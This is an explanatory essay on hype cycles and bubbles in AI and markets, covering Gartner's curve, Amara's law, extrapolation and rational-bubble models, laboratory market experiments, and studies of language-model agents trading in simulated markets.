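# Hype cycles in AI: why expectations can overshoot and correct

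## What is a hype cycle, and what is it that overshoots?

A hype cycle is a pattern in which expectations of a new technology rise faster than its real value, fall back, and sometimes recover. The name comes from a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, drew in 1995 to show the ups and downs she had noticed in emerging technologies. She drew it for a single report, but colleagues and clients liked it enough that Gartner made it an annual publication. The firm now issues separate charts for many fields, including several within AI, and companies use them to decide when to adopt new technologies.

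The hype cycle curve rises steeply to a peak, drops into a trough, and then rises gently to a level below the peak. Gartner explains its five stages alongside its reports, including the Chinese-language *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), which covers AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. At the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking, often before anyone has a usable product. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof. The Trough of Disillusionment follows when the excitement wears off and early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, those early adopters begin to see benefits, and others work out how to fit the technology into their own organisations. At the Plateau of Productivity, the technology goes mainstream.

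Gartner says technologies usually take three to five years to move through the cycle, though some drop out. One of its analysts has explained that a technology sometimes enters the trough and never comes out because it has become obsolete or been absorbed into something else. The curve therefore describes the technologies that survive rather than forecasting what a new one will do, and people who have reviewed old charts found that few technologies completed the cycle.

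### The vertical axis

According to Gartner, the vertical axis "measures expectations", and the horizontal axis relates those expectations to the technology's proven value over time. But the vertical axis has no unit, and Gartner does not specify whose expectations count, or whether they concern technical performance, sales, profit or usefulness to a buyer. The stage descriptions mix several of these. Talk marks the trigger, reports of low returns mark the trough, and wide adoption marks the plateau.

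Gartner's reasons for a particular placement show the same mixture. In *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, Gartner puts agents at the peak because of "extraordinary market attention and aggressive adoption intent". Its survey of technology executives found that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. But attention and purchasing plans are different things, and neither is quite an expectation of value. A company may plan to buy agents while expecting little from them, because its competitors are buying. Wells Stringham, who helps mid-sized companies put AI to use, reports this in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026), where he complains of budgets based on press releases and fear of falling behind.

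A bigger difficulty is that the hype cycle has only one curve. If its height meant value, the trough would imply that the technology had got worse, which seldom happens. If its height means expectations, the chart leaves out value, so readers can't tell how far apart the two are. This matters more to someone asking whether expectations have gone too far than to a manager who wants a rough sense of timing.

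The hype cycle model has two curves, one for what people expect of a technology and one for the value its users and owners get. Expectations compound because each success story attracts new enthusiasts, who produce more stories. Value grows more slowly because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new tool before they benefit from it. A gap opens between expectations and value, and at some point it closes.

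Suppose, with invented numbers, that value and expectations both start at 100, and that value grows by 20% a year while expectations grow by 50%. After three years, value stands at 173 and expectations at about 338, nearly twice as high. Expectations could then fall by 49% to match value, in the kind of crash that people remember. They could also stop rising until value, still growing at 20% a year, caught up three years and eight months later, without a crash. The second outcome is less newsworthy, so a history based on famous crashes will probably undercount it.

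Expectations are about the future, so a gap between what people expect of AI in 2030 and what they have in 2026 is not in itself an error. Something overshoots only when it exceeds the level that the underlying value supports, including benefits still to come.

### Four things that can overshoot

"Expectations" covers at least four quantities that observers can measure separately.

Media attention is the easiest to count, in articles or searches, but the hardest to judge, because there is no correct number of articles about a technology. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was the main subject of technology news from late 2022 until late 2024, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025). Coverage can shrink because a technology failed or because it became ordinary, so a drop in attention is weak evidence of either.

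Forecasts of capability are claims about what a technology will be able to do by some date. Anyone can check them if the forecaster gives a date and critics judge the forecast by that date. When scientists released the first draft of the human genome in 2000, Bill Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation. Matt Ridley recalls in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that ten years later, genomics had delivered relatively little of medical use and many critics called it hype. The critics may have been right, but Clinton was talking about his listeners' grandchildren, so ten years was too soon to refute him.

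A technology can also perform as forecast and still disappoint the people who pay for it. In an October article on its general AI chart, Gartner (2026) observed that worries about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and earn back their cost.

Investment is the money that companies commit to research, equipment and buildings, and it can be judged against the income it must eventually bring in. Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, the cost of financing it and a 12% return on the invested capital. If AI providers keep spending at their current pace, Gartner estimates that over $3.5 trillion of the money put into AI infrastructure may be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that assets would be written down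 because they are worth less than the books show. This estimate does not establish that the income will fall short.

Share prices are the fourth quantity, and the quickest to move. They can overshoot for some companies while undershooting for others. Stringham gives the example of the internet in 1996, parts of which were wildly overvalued and other parts undervalued. People can easily confuse overspending with overpricing. As AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, Stringham cited a Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI (the share who saw too much investment minus the share who saw too little). Those managers were judging what companies spend, and could still have thought the shares of the firms selling the equipment were cheap.

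The four do not have to peak together, and recently they don't seem to have. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Gartner's 2025 chart for AI placed generative AI in the trough, with expectations cooling. More than a year later, Gartner still described AI investment as strong, though the benefits were uneven.

### Value, bubbles and corrections

Judging an overshoot in prices requires something to compare the price with. Economists use fundamental value: what an asset is worth from the income it will yield, discounted to today. Discounting reflects the fact that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now could earn a return in the meantime. If an asset yields income C₁ after one year, C₂ after two and so on, and r is the yearly return that investors require, its fundamental value is

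V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Suppose a rack of computer chips earns $100 a year for three years and is then worthless. At a required return of 10%, it is worth about $249 today. If it earns $100 a year for five years instead, it is worth about $379. The chips are identical, so the whole difference in value comes from the forecast of their useful life.

A boom and bust is a large rise in prices followed by a large fall, whatever the cause. For example, a share might climb from $20 to $60 and drop back to $25. A bubble is a boom and bust in which prices exceeded fundamental value. Buyers who know that the rack will last three years, and pay $379 anyway because they hope to sell it to someone else for $400, are taking part in a bubble. If engineers instead had good grounds to expect the rack to last five years, and a much better chip arrived early and made it obsolete, the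 price would fall just as far, but the buyers would have made a reasonable bet that failed.

The two cases look the same on a price chart. Fundamental value depends on future income, so people can only estimate it at the time. Arguments over whether a past boom was a bubble therefore tend to become arguments over what buyers could reasonably have believed.

Extrapolation means forecasting that a recent rate of growth will continue. For example, an analyst might see that a firm's sales have doubled in each of the past two years and forecast two more doublings. Such a forecast may be right. Extrapolation leads expectations to overshoot only when growth slows and forecasts still assume the earlier rate.

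"Correction" has two meanings. In general use, it is the fall of a price, a forecast or a level of spending back towards the underlying value, as when the five-year rack drops from $379 to $249 once everyone learns that it will last only three years. In market reports, it is any fall of 10% or more from a peak. A share that falls from $100 to $88 has had a correction in the second sense, even if it was worth $120 all along and the fall took it further from its value.

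### Amara's remark

People who discuss hype cycles often quote Roy Amara, who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. He said that people usually overrate what a technology will do in the short run and underrate what it will do in the long run, which others named Amara's law. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026) attributes the bias to two separate oversights. Excited people overlook the mundane reasons why a new technology has little immediate impact, and they also fail to see how its consequences compound over long periods. Ridley estimates that we expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little over the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. He bases this on a handful of cases, not a measurement.

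The origin of the remark is unclear. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates Amara's wording to 1978 but also cites *Libraries of the Future* (1965), in which the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Licklider was already calling this "a modern maxim". Bill Gates published a version in 1996 that used two years and ten years, and the quotation collection WIST (2023) traces similar phrases to the 1960s.

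The fullest account comes from Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade from 1984. Saffo told Ridley that the first instance is probably buried in some report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s, and that vaguer forms go back to the early 1900s. Amara considered it an observation and was uncomfortable having a law named after him. Saffo credits him with stating the idea crisply and applying it to business forecasting.

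Amara's remark and Fenn's Gartner curve differ more than people assume. On the curve, the technology settles below its early peak. In Amara's version, its effects end up larger than people had expected, and there need not be a crash on the way. People can also expect too little of a technology after a disappointment. Ridley quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by 2005 or so the internet's effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's.

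The remark is a weak guide to any particular technology, though. It doesn't specify how long the short run or the long run is, so a believer can always ask for more time. It also draws on technologies that lasted, since those that never came out of the trough had no long-run effects to underestimate.

### AI on the 2026 charts

Gartner places different AI technologies at different points on the hype cycle. Agents are at the peak of its 2026 chart for agentic AI, and they got there quickly. BigDATAwire noted that agents were missing from Gartner's 2024 chart of emerging technologies but were at the top of the 2025 edition, by which time a handful of other AI categories had dropped off the chart.

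Generative AI has moved further along the cycle. Gartner's 2026 chart for the field covers 30 technologies, none of which had reached the Plateau of Productivity, according to Chi-gyu Hwang of Digital Today, who was relaying a story in The Register. Applications such as coding assistants, video generators and summarising tools were on the Slope of Enlightenment. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI*, published in July 2026, Gartner named large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, as the most mature technology on the chart. It expected virtual assistants and generative AI applications to reach the plateau soon.

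These positions depend heavily on how Gartner draws the categories. Most agents run on large language models, so much the same technology is near the plateau under one label and at the peak under another. Gartner acknowledges something close to this when it describes agentic AI as a collection of technologies that mature at different speeds. That is sensible advice for a buyer choosing among products, but dividing AI into categories also makes the curve hard to refute. When excitement moves from chatbots to agents, the old label falls into the trough and a new one rises to the peak, even if expectations of AI as a whole have never fallen.

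## How can expectations outgrow the value behind them, and why do they turn?

Overshoots usually start with a real advance. A company releases a product that works, its sales or share price climbs, and people who hear about it forecast further gains. Some of them buy shares, which pushes the price up again. The new rise seems to confirm the forecast, so more people make it. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each round starts the next.

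The loop lasts only as long as growth keeps up with expectations. Suppose a share rises by $10 a month for half a year, and buyers start to count on $10 a month. If it then rises by only $4, every owner still gains, but those who bought expecting another $10 are disappointed and some sell. The price drops, and people who forecast from recent price changes now expect it to drop further. A slowdown is enough to cause this, even if nothing goes wrong with the technology.

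### Promises that attract money

Promises can have a similar effect, often before there are shares to buy. Sociologists who study expectations, among them Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and Nik Brown, treat a promise about a technology as an act with consequences. A laboratory that promises a better battery may win a grant because of that promise. The funder then holds the laboratory to it, and rival laboratories start battery projects because they fear being left behind. The added money and effort make the battery more likely to exist. So expectations can raise a technology's value, and a loss of faith can deprive a project that would have worked of money and effort.

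*What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Funk, 2019) describes how many people gain from raising expectations. Consultants, whose numbers have grown about fivefold since 1970, win clients by arguing that existing skills and business models are out of date. University press offices imply that a product is close when the researchers know it is years away. Websites that depend on page views attract more readers with enthusiastic coverage.

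Funk gives the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast that the field would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. By 2019 the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, its most celebrated products, was far below $5 billion. The two figures cover different sets of products, but the gap is still enormous.

People with a motive to exaggerate can still be right, though. In 2019, Funk included AI among the technologies he considered overhyped, and it has advanced a long way since.

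### What investors say they expect

Surveys provide the most direct evidence that investors extrapolate. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared six surveys covering different periods between 1963 and 2011. Respondents included ordinary investors, newsletter writers and the finance chiefs of large American companies. They tended to be more optimistic after share prices had risen, and this pattern was clear in five of the six surveys.

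Among investors surveyed by the polling company Gallup, a 20% rise in the market over the past year went with an expected return about 1.8 percentage points higher for the next. Greenwood and Shleifer converted the answers into percentages and found that these investors expected the most in January 2000, about 14.3% for the coming year, weeks before internet shares peaked. They expected the least, 3.9%, in February 2009, weeks before the market began to recover from the financial crisis. On average across the surveys, the return from a year earlier counted only about a tenth as much in shaping expectations as the return in the latest quarter.

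Many economists distrust surveys because they think people answer carelessly or mean something else by "return". Greenwood and Shleifer argued that respondents acted on their answers, because more money flowed into funds that buy shares when optimism was high. Earnings growth and unemployment explained little of that optimism once past returns and the price level were accounted for, although both should matter to someone estimating what companies are worth.

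High expectations also tended to come before low returns. Over the following twelve months, the relationship was negative in all six surveys but statistically clear in only two, one of which had just 22 observations. The evidence that investors extrapolate is stronger than the evidence that they are wrong in any given year.

Later work is consistent with the first claim. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) cite three other sets of survey results in which investors expected higher returns in good times. But all of this evidence concerns the stock market as a whole, and people may think differently about a single new technology with a short record.

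### How extrapolation makes a boom and ends it

Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, built a model of how such investors would affect prices. They wanted to explain why booms from the Dutch tulip trade to the internet began with good news, and to find out whether a bubble could outlast that news.

The model has one risky asset, which makes a single payment at the end of its life, and two kinds of investor. Fundamental traders, 30% of the total, buy when the price is below their estimate of the asset's value and sell when it is above. The other 70% are extrapolators. They rely about 90% on a growth signal, an average of past price changes in which recent ones count most, and about 10% on the fundamental traders' estimate of value, so they notice when the asset is expensive but give more weight to its recent rise. Nobody can sell short, that is, borrow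 the asset and sell it in the hope of buying it back for less.

In the main example, investors initially expect the final payment to be 100. After ten quiet quarters, four quarters of good news raise that expectation by 18 in total, but the price rises by more than twice as much.

The price overshoots because of the order in which traders leave and re-enter the market. At first the fundamental traders sell to the extrapolators, which holds the price down. One quarter later the asset is so expensive that the fundamental traders have sold all their holdings, and because they cannot sell short, they cannot push the price lower. The extrapolators then trade among themselves, and the price keeps rising after the good news has stopped. About nine quarters after the good news ends, the price has fallen far enough that the fundamental traders start to buy again.

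The fall needs no bad news because of the way the growth signal works. Each quarter, the new signal is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest price change:

new signal = 0.9 × old signal + 0.1 × latest price change

Suppose the signal is 5. It stays at 5 if the price rises by 5, but drops to 4.7 if the price rises by only 2, even though the investor has just made money. Extrapolators stay equally enthusiastic only if price rises are as large as the ones they remember. Good news can produce rises that large for a while, but when it stops, each rise is smaller than the last and the extrapolators buy less.

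News takes time to have its full effect. With the numbers Barberis and colleagues chose, a piece of good news worth 1 adds about 0.9 to the overpricing a quarter later and about 2.3 four quarters later, after several rounds of buying. By eight quarters, the effect has fallen to about 1.1. The largest bubbles therefore follow a run of news that keeps improving and then tails off.

Larger shocks can set off what Barberis and colleagues call a price spiral. The price gets so high that the more cautious extrapolators also sell all their holdings. The most excited ones then hold the asset and bid its price higher still. In their example, about half the extrapolators have left the market by the peak.

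These results depend on the researchers' assumptions, particularly the large share of extrapolators, and the bubbles shrink when there are more fundamental traders. Barberis and colleagues also decline to judge whether prices in real booms exceeded value. They show that ordinary extrapolation is enough to produce the pattern, although other economists can derive bubbles with rational investors too.

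### A worked illustration

A much simpler model, with invented numbers, isolates the condition for an overshoot. Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio of price to value. When x is 0, the price equals the value, and when x is 0.1, the price is about 10% above it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) uses the same quantity in a framework for judging AI shares and calls it residual exuberance.

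The gap changes from one step to the next according to the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + a[x(t) − x(t−1)] − b·x(t)

The term with a represents extrapolation. Buyers take the last change and add a fraction a of it again. The term with b represents the pull towards value. At each step, bargain hunters or sceptics close a fraction b of the gap. For simplicity, value stays constant after the initial breakthrough, so every change in the gap is a change in price.

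Suppose a breakthrough raises value by about 65% before the price has reacted. The price is then 61% of value, and x is −0.5, both at step 0 and in the period before it. Let a be 0.8 and b be 0.1. In the first step only the pull acts, raising x by 0.05 to −0.45. In the second step the pull adds 0.045, and extrapolators respond to the first rise by adding 80% of it, or 0.04, so x reaches −0.365.

The table gives the price as a percentage of value for three strengths of extrapolation.

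| Step | a = 0.2 | a = 0.8 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 3 | 71 | 77 | 81 |
| 6 | 80 | 104 | 136 |
| 9 | 86 | 118 | 189 |
| 12 | 91 | 113 | 158 |
| 15 | 94 | 101 | 86 |
| 18 | 96 | 95 | 48 |

With weak extrapolation, the price rises gradually to value and never passes it. With the extrapolation strength a set to 0.8, it passes value at step 6, peaks 18% above it at step 9, and later dips to about 5% below. The price rises fastest at step 4, while it is still below value, then by less at each step until the peak. At step 9 the latest rise is only 0.019, so extrapolators add 0.015 to the price while the pull towards value subtracts 0.017. The price then starts to fall, and extrapolators begin selling.

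The threshold between the two outcomes follows from a standard method for equations of this kind, which is to look for solutions that multiply by a constant factor λ at each step. Substituting x(t) = λᵗ gives

λ² − (1 + a − b)λ + a = 0

The gap swings from one side of zero to the other when this equation has no real solutions, which happens when (1 + a − b)² is less than 4a. For a below 1, that simplifies to

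a > (1 − √b)²

When b is 0.1, the price overshoots if a is above about 0.47. Just above that threshold the overshoot is barely noticeable, and at a = 0.6 the price peaks 2% above value. In the last column of the table, it reaches 90% above value at step 10 and falls to 56% below it at step 20. Each step multiplies the size of the swings by √a, so they shrink when a is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

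A stronger pull towards value lowers the threshold, because a price that moves quickly towards value gives extrapolators a bigger recent rise to project. At b = 0.25, the threshold is an extrapolation of 0.25.

In a real boom, a and b change as people join and leave, and the value keeps changing too. Nobody knows a, b or the value during the boom, so the model cannot be used to predict when expectations will peak.

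### Delay

Companies can also build too much without any hype. Factories, cables and data centres take time to finish, so whoever orders them has to guess what demand will be when they open.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's customers want 100 units a quarter at the start and 20 more each quarter after that. New capacity takes four quarters to arrive. In the fifth quarter after the start, demand reaches 200, and the company orders enough capacity to meet the 280 units it would need four quarters later if the trend continued. Demand then stops growing. When the capacity arrives, the company can make 80 more units a quarter than it can sell. If building took only one quarter, the company would have ordered capacity for 220 units, and the excess would be 20. The excess equals the growth per quarter times the delay in quarters, so a forecasting error that is harmless in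 a business with short lead times can ruin one with long lead times, as telecoms companies found after laying fibre-optic cable in the 1990s.

In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) tested how well people cope with this. They asked 122 students in a management course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run a simulated company launching a new product against one computer-controlled competitor. Each run lasted ten simulated years. Every quarter, the student set a price and a target capacity. Capacity moved towards the target with an average delay of four quarters. Orders took off as buyers told other people about the product, then dropped to replacement purchases once most potential customers had bought one.

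In one student's first run, which was typical, orders peaked at about 2.7 million units in quarter 12. The student kept raising the capacity target until quarter 16, partly because a backlog of unfilled orders made demand look larger than it was. Capacity peaked at 3.7 million units in quarter 18, just as orders reached their lowest point, and by quarter 21 the company had lost a total of $475 million.

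Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple rule that aimed for half the market, projected the latest growth in demand, adjusted for any backlog and charged a fixed markup over cost. Although the rule did not account for the market filling up, it earned more than the student in 492 of 565 runs, and the students' profits averaged less than 24% of the rule's. The students did worst where word of mouth was strong and the product lasted a long time, since both make the peak in orders higher relative to later orders. They lost $121 million on average there, while the rule made $229 million.

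With practice, the students' average profit rose from 13% of what the rule earned in the first run to 63% in the fifth, but by then the improvement had stalled. They did not improve on the difficult conditions relative to the easy ones, which suggests they had learned roughly how large this market was but little about why it boomed and collapsed.

Paich and Sterman's finding fits awkwardly with the idea that overshoots come from extrapolation. They estimated how students set capacity and found almost no response to the growth rate of demand. Students had too little capacity during the boom and cut it too slowly afterwards, and a rule that did extrapolate made more money. Overbuilding came from the delay in adjusting capacity and the sudden end of growth, and the students made it worse by reacting late to orders.

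The setting was artificial and the students' losses could not bankrupt them, but the pattern resembles what happened at the video-game company Atari. Paich and Sterman report that Atari's sales rose from $35 million in 1976 to over $2 billion a few years later. The company lost $539 million in 1983 as the market became glutted.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

With a real boom, people can always argue that buyers had good reasons at the time. An experimenter can remove that argument by fixing an asset's value and telling every trader what it is. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) did this with a share that paid a random dividend, whose odds every trader knew, after each of 15 or 30 trading periods. Fourteen of the 22 markets produced a bubble followed by a crash.

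Porter and Smith's *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* reviews 72 markets of this type. In the standard design, a share pays an average of 24 cents a period for 15 periods, so it is worth $3.60 at the start, $3.36 after the first dividend, and 24 cents in the last period. The experimenters announced the current value before each period, and traders kept their earnings in real money.

Even so, new traders typically pushed the price to two or three times its value. The boom usually lasted 10 or 11 of the 15 periods, and the price nearly always crashed to value by the end. When the experimenters paid participants to forecast the next period's average price, the average forecast extrapolated from past prices, missing every jump and turning point and catching up one period late. The number of bids minus the number of offers in the previous period predicted the price's direction better than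 these forecasts did.

Porter and Smith examined the obvious explanations for bubbles. Bubbles were no smaller when the dividend was fixed, so uncertainty about dividends was not responsible. They also formed when business people and professional share dealers traded instead of students, and one of the most severe came from a group of small-business owners in Tucson, Arizona. Letting traders sell short did not shrink bubbles significantly. Letting them borrow to buy made bubbles larger, though this result comes from only two markets with new traders. Limits on how far the price could move in one period also seemed to make bubbles worse, possibly because traders felt safer and held on for longer, and then nobody would buy when the price did fall.

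Another experiment tested whether well-informed investors will correct a mispriced market. Three graduate students read the 1988 paper, then traded with extra information about bids and offers against people who had not read it. When the others were new to the game, the three sold as many shares as the rules allowed, including borrowed ones, and reached their limit by period 11, but the bubble continued. The three kept the price near value only when the other traders had played before and the three could sell short.

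Only experience seemed to prevent bubbles. Porter and Smith measured a bubble's size as the gap between the price's highest and lowest deviations from the share's value, divided by the share's starting value. It averaged 1.21 with new traders, 0.75 with traders who had played once before, and 0.10 with those who had played twice, though the last two averages come from four and three markets. Experience helped when the same people returned to the same kind of market, whereas a new technology brings in new investors and an asset that nobody has traded before.

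Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) dispute even this much, based on their own experiments in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*.

A separate complaint concerns the design. The share's value falls by the same amount every period until it reaches zero, and few real shares behave like that, so traders might be slow to see the decline rather than eager to gamble on a rise. Later experimenters answered this by holding value constant. In one such market, which the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues ran in 2008, six people predicted the price of a share over 50 periods, and their average prediction determined the price:

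price = (average prediction + 3) / 1.05

In this market, the average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so a share is worth 60. If everyone predicts a price of 60, the price is 60. If everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so the prediction is nearly right even though it is far above the share's value. The gap between price and value shrinks by only about 5% a period, and predictions of a continued rise can easily outweigh that. People formed bubbles in this market as well.

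### AI traders

Researchers have recently tested large language models as market traders. An early comparison, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found that the models of the time were less prone to bubbles than people. Newer results are more mixed.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (*Machine Spirits*, 2026) ran the 2008 prediction market with 15 models from five companies and institutes. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above five times the correct value of 60 for at least three periods. Some models settled on the correct value, some small ones neither settled on it nor formed bubbles, and others produced bubbles much like those of human players.

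In markets that mixed several models, the price could settle at the share's value in one run and go through repeated bubbles in the next, with the same line-up and no outside news. More capable models did not reliably steady the price. When Saxena and colleagues placed them among trend followers, they began to follow trends too. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, appeared to reason about what the others would predict, which raised its profits and made the price swing more. This is sensible behaviour, because forecasters in these markets earn money by matching the price, whatever the share is worth.

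In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had AI agents trade shares in a market modelled on the 1988 one, except that each share's value stayed at 14. They tested 14 models, usually with 20 copies of one model trading at a time. The agents forecast from recent price changes and held on to losing shares while selling winners, as human investors often do. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do. During bubbles, their written reasoning included plans to chase momentum and to ride the bubble.

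The agents probably picked up these habits from the financial writing in their training data, as Ouyang and Sui suggest, so the habits are not independent evidence about human nature. But the agents allow a test that would be impossible with people. The bubbles shrank when Ouyang and Sui rewrote the agents' instructions to suppress particular biases, and grew when the instructions strengthened those biases. This is better evidence that beliefs cause bubbles than any survey, because only the instructions changed.

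In another simulation, reported in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), AI traders brought prices closer to value, and the effect grew as they replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. The experimenters had anchored the price to a value that moved independently of the trading, and the agents could tell how far the price was from that value.

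## Can prices rise and crash without anyone being foolish?

Investors who extrapolate can cause a boom and a crash, but so can investors who reason well from what they know. Economists have found several ways this can happen. Buyers may knowingly pay more than an asset's fundamental value, with good reason. Or the price may equal fundamental value throughout, while that value rises and falls as people learn more about the technology.

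### Buying a bubble on purpose

An overpriced share can be a fair purchase if the buyer has a good enough chance of selling it for more. In 1982 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson set out the standard version of this idea, the rational bubble. They divided the price into two parts:

price = fundamental value + bubble

The bubble part pays no income, so it rewards its owner only by growing. Suppose that buyers require a yearly return r, and that the bubble has a probability π of surviving each year and otherwise vanishes. Owners earn r on average only if a surviving bubble grows each year by

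(1 + r)/π − 1

If investors require a 5% return and an asset has a 10% chance each year of collapsing to zero, its price must rise 16.7% in each year without a collapse to keep them from selling. If the chance of collapse is 20%, the price must rise 31%. A higher chance of a crash therefore requires a faster rise beforehand.

The table shows a hypothetical share with a value of 100 and a bubble of 10 on top. The required return is 5% a year. The value grows by 3% a year, and the share pays the other 2% as income.

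| Year | Value | Bubble | Bubble as share of price | Chance of lasting this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 9% | 100% |
| 10 | 134 | 47 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 181 | 218 | 55% | 12% |
| 30 | 243 | 1,020 | 81% | 4% |

Someone who holds the share in year 20 earns about 11% over the following year if the bubble survives and loses about 52% if it bursts. With a 90% chance of survival and a 10% chance of bursting, the average return is 5%, so buying in year 20 is as fair a deal as buying in any other year. Rational investors can be certain that the bubble will eventually collapse without knowing when, according to *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey of the theory from the Reserve Bank of Australia.

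The same arithmetic makes it hard for a rational bubble to start. If the bubble is zero today, its average size next year must also be zero. The bubble can't be negative, because the owner of a share can always throw the share away, so it must be zero in every outcome. A rational bubble must therefore be in the price from the first day of trading. That doesn't fit an established company whose shares take off after a breakthrough, though it could fit companies that list their shares in the middle of a boom.

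### Why the bubble cannot outgrow the economy

Suppose the economy around this share produces 1,000 a year at the start and also grows by 3% a year. In year 37 the bubble would exceed the economy's annual output, and nobody could afford to buy it. Buyers in year 36 would foresee this and refuse to buy, so buyers in year 35 would refuse as well, and so on back to the present. If everyone reasons this way, the bubble never starts.

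Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, worked out when this argument holds. In his model, people work and save while young, then sell their assets to the next generation when old. A bubble has to grow at the interest rate. If that rate is above the economy's growth rate, the bubble eventually becomes too big for the young to buy, so no bubble can exist. If the economy grows faster than the interest rate, bubbles can exist up to a maximum starting size. A bubble that starts at the maximum keeps pace with the economy indefinitely, while a smaller one grows more slowly than the economy. Bubbles also draw savings away from productive investment.

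The bubbles in Tirole's model never burst. A bubble that can burst has to grow faster while it lasts, so fewer economies can sustain one. Tirole also claimed that under some conditions an economy must have a bubble, but Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, gave a counterexample to part of that claim.

The result settles whether a bubble can exist among perfectly rational buyers, but it is almost useless for predicting when one will end. In the example above, 98% of such bubbles would have burst before they reached the limit in year 37. The backward reasoning also works only if every buyer is sure that all the others will follow it. If some have doubts, a limit decades away has little effect on today's price. Unsustainable growth alone doesn't identify a bubble, because a fairly priced young company whose sales are doubling can't grow like that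 for ever.

### Uncertain growth is worth paying for

A price can also soar and crash without ever leaving fundamental value. If a share's income grows at a constant rate g for ever, the discounting formula for fundamental value simplifies to what economists call the Gordon growth model:

price / next year's income = 1/(r − g)

With a discount rate of 10% and income that is certain to grow 6% a year forever, a share is worth 25 times next year's income. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 4% or 8%. The average is still 6%, but the share is worth 16.7 times income at 4% growth and 50 times at 8%, an average of 33.3. Uncertainty raises the fair price by a third because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away.

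If investors then learn that growth will be 4%, the multiple drops from 33.3 to 16.7 and the price halves. If they learn instead that it will be 8%, the price rises by half. Either way, the buyers at 33.3 paid the right price given what was known at the time.

Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, applied this idea to the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index that rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, then fell back to 1,114 by October 2002. They argued that critics who said internet companies would need impossible growth to justify such prices had treated growth as known. A share priced at 50 times income, with a discount rate of 20%, needs growth of 18% if growth is certain. If growth could be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06%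 is enough.

That example is weaker than it looks. Its growth rates range up to 19.99%, just below the 20% at which the formula gives an infinite price. Growth above 19% has only a 7% chance but accounts for about 62% of the share's value, and no company can grow that fast forever.

Because this formula cannot handle companies that pay no dividends, Pástor and Veronesi built a model in which a company's unusual profits fade slowly and competition may wipe them out at any moment. They found that investors would have had to be very uncertain for Nasdaq prices to be fair at the peak, but considered this plausible because that much uncertainty would make prices about as volatile as they actually were. They also pointed out that prices reacted unusually strongly to earnings announcements in the late 1990s, as one would expect if investors knew little about the companies beforehand.

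Uncertainty about growth raises prices more when investors require lower returns. In the example with 4% or 8% growth, cutting the discount rate from 10% to 9% increases the premium for uncertainty from 33% to 80%. Pástor and Veronesi argued that the extra return investors demanded for holding shares was unusually low at the time, so uncertainty raised prices more than usual. They accepted that some investors had behaved irrationally and claimed only that the peak could be explained without irrationality.

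### When success lowers the price

Uncertainty raises a share's value only as long as it doesn't also raise the return that investors require. While a technology is small, uncertainty about it usually doesn't raise that return. If the technology fails, its shareholders lose money but everyone else's income is unaffected, and investors can dilute the risk by holding many other shares. But if the whole economy comes to depend on the technology, a disappointment would hurt everyone at once, no mixture of shares would protect against it, and investors would want a higher return for bearing the risk.

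In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi built a model around this change. A new technology arrives, and nobody knows whether it will raise or lower productivity. A few firms try it while other firms wait to see the results. If the evidence is good enough, the whole economy switches to the technology, at a cost and irreversibly.

Good news about the technology affects its firms' shares in two ways. It raises the income that investors expect, which pushes the price up, and it makes a general switch to it more likely, which raises the required return and pushes the price down. The effect on income is larger early on, when a switch is very unlikely, but the effect on the required return is larger close to the switch. For example, a share that will pay $4 next year, with 6% growth and a 10% required return, is worth $100. If good news raises expected growth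 to 7% but also raises the required return to 12%, the share is worth $80.

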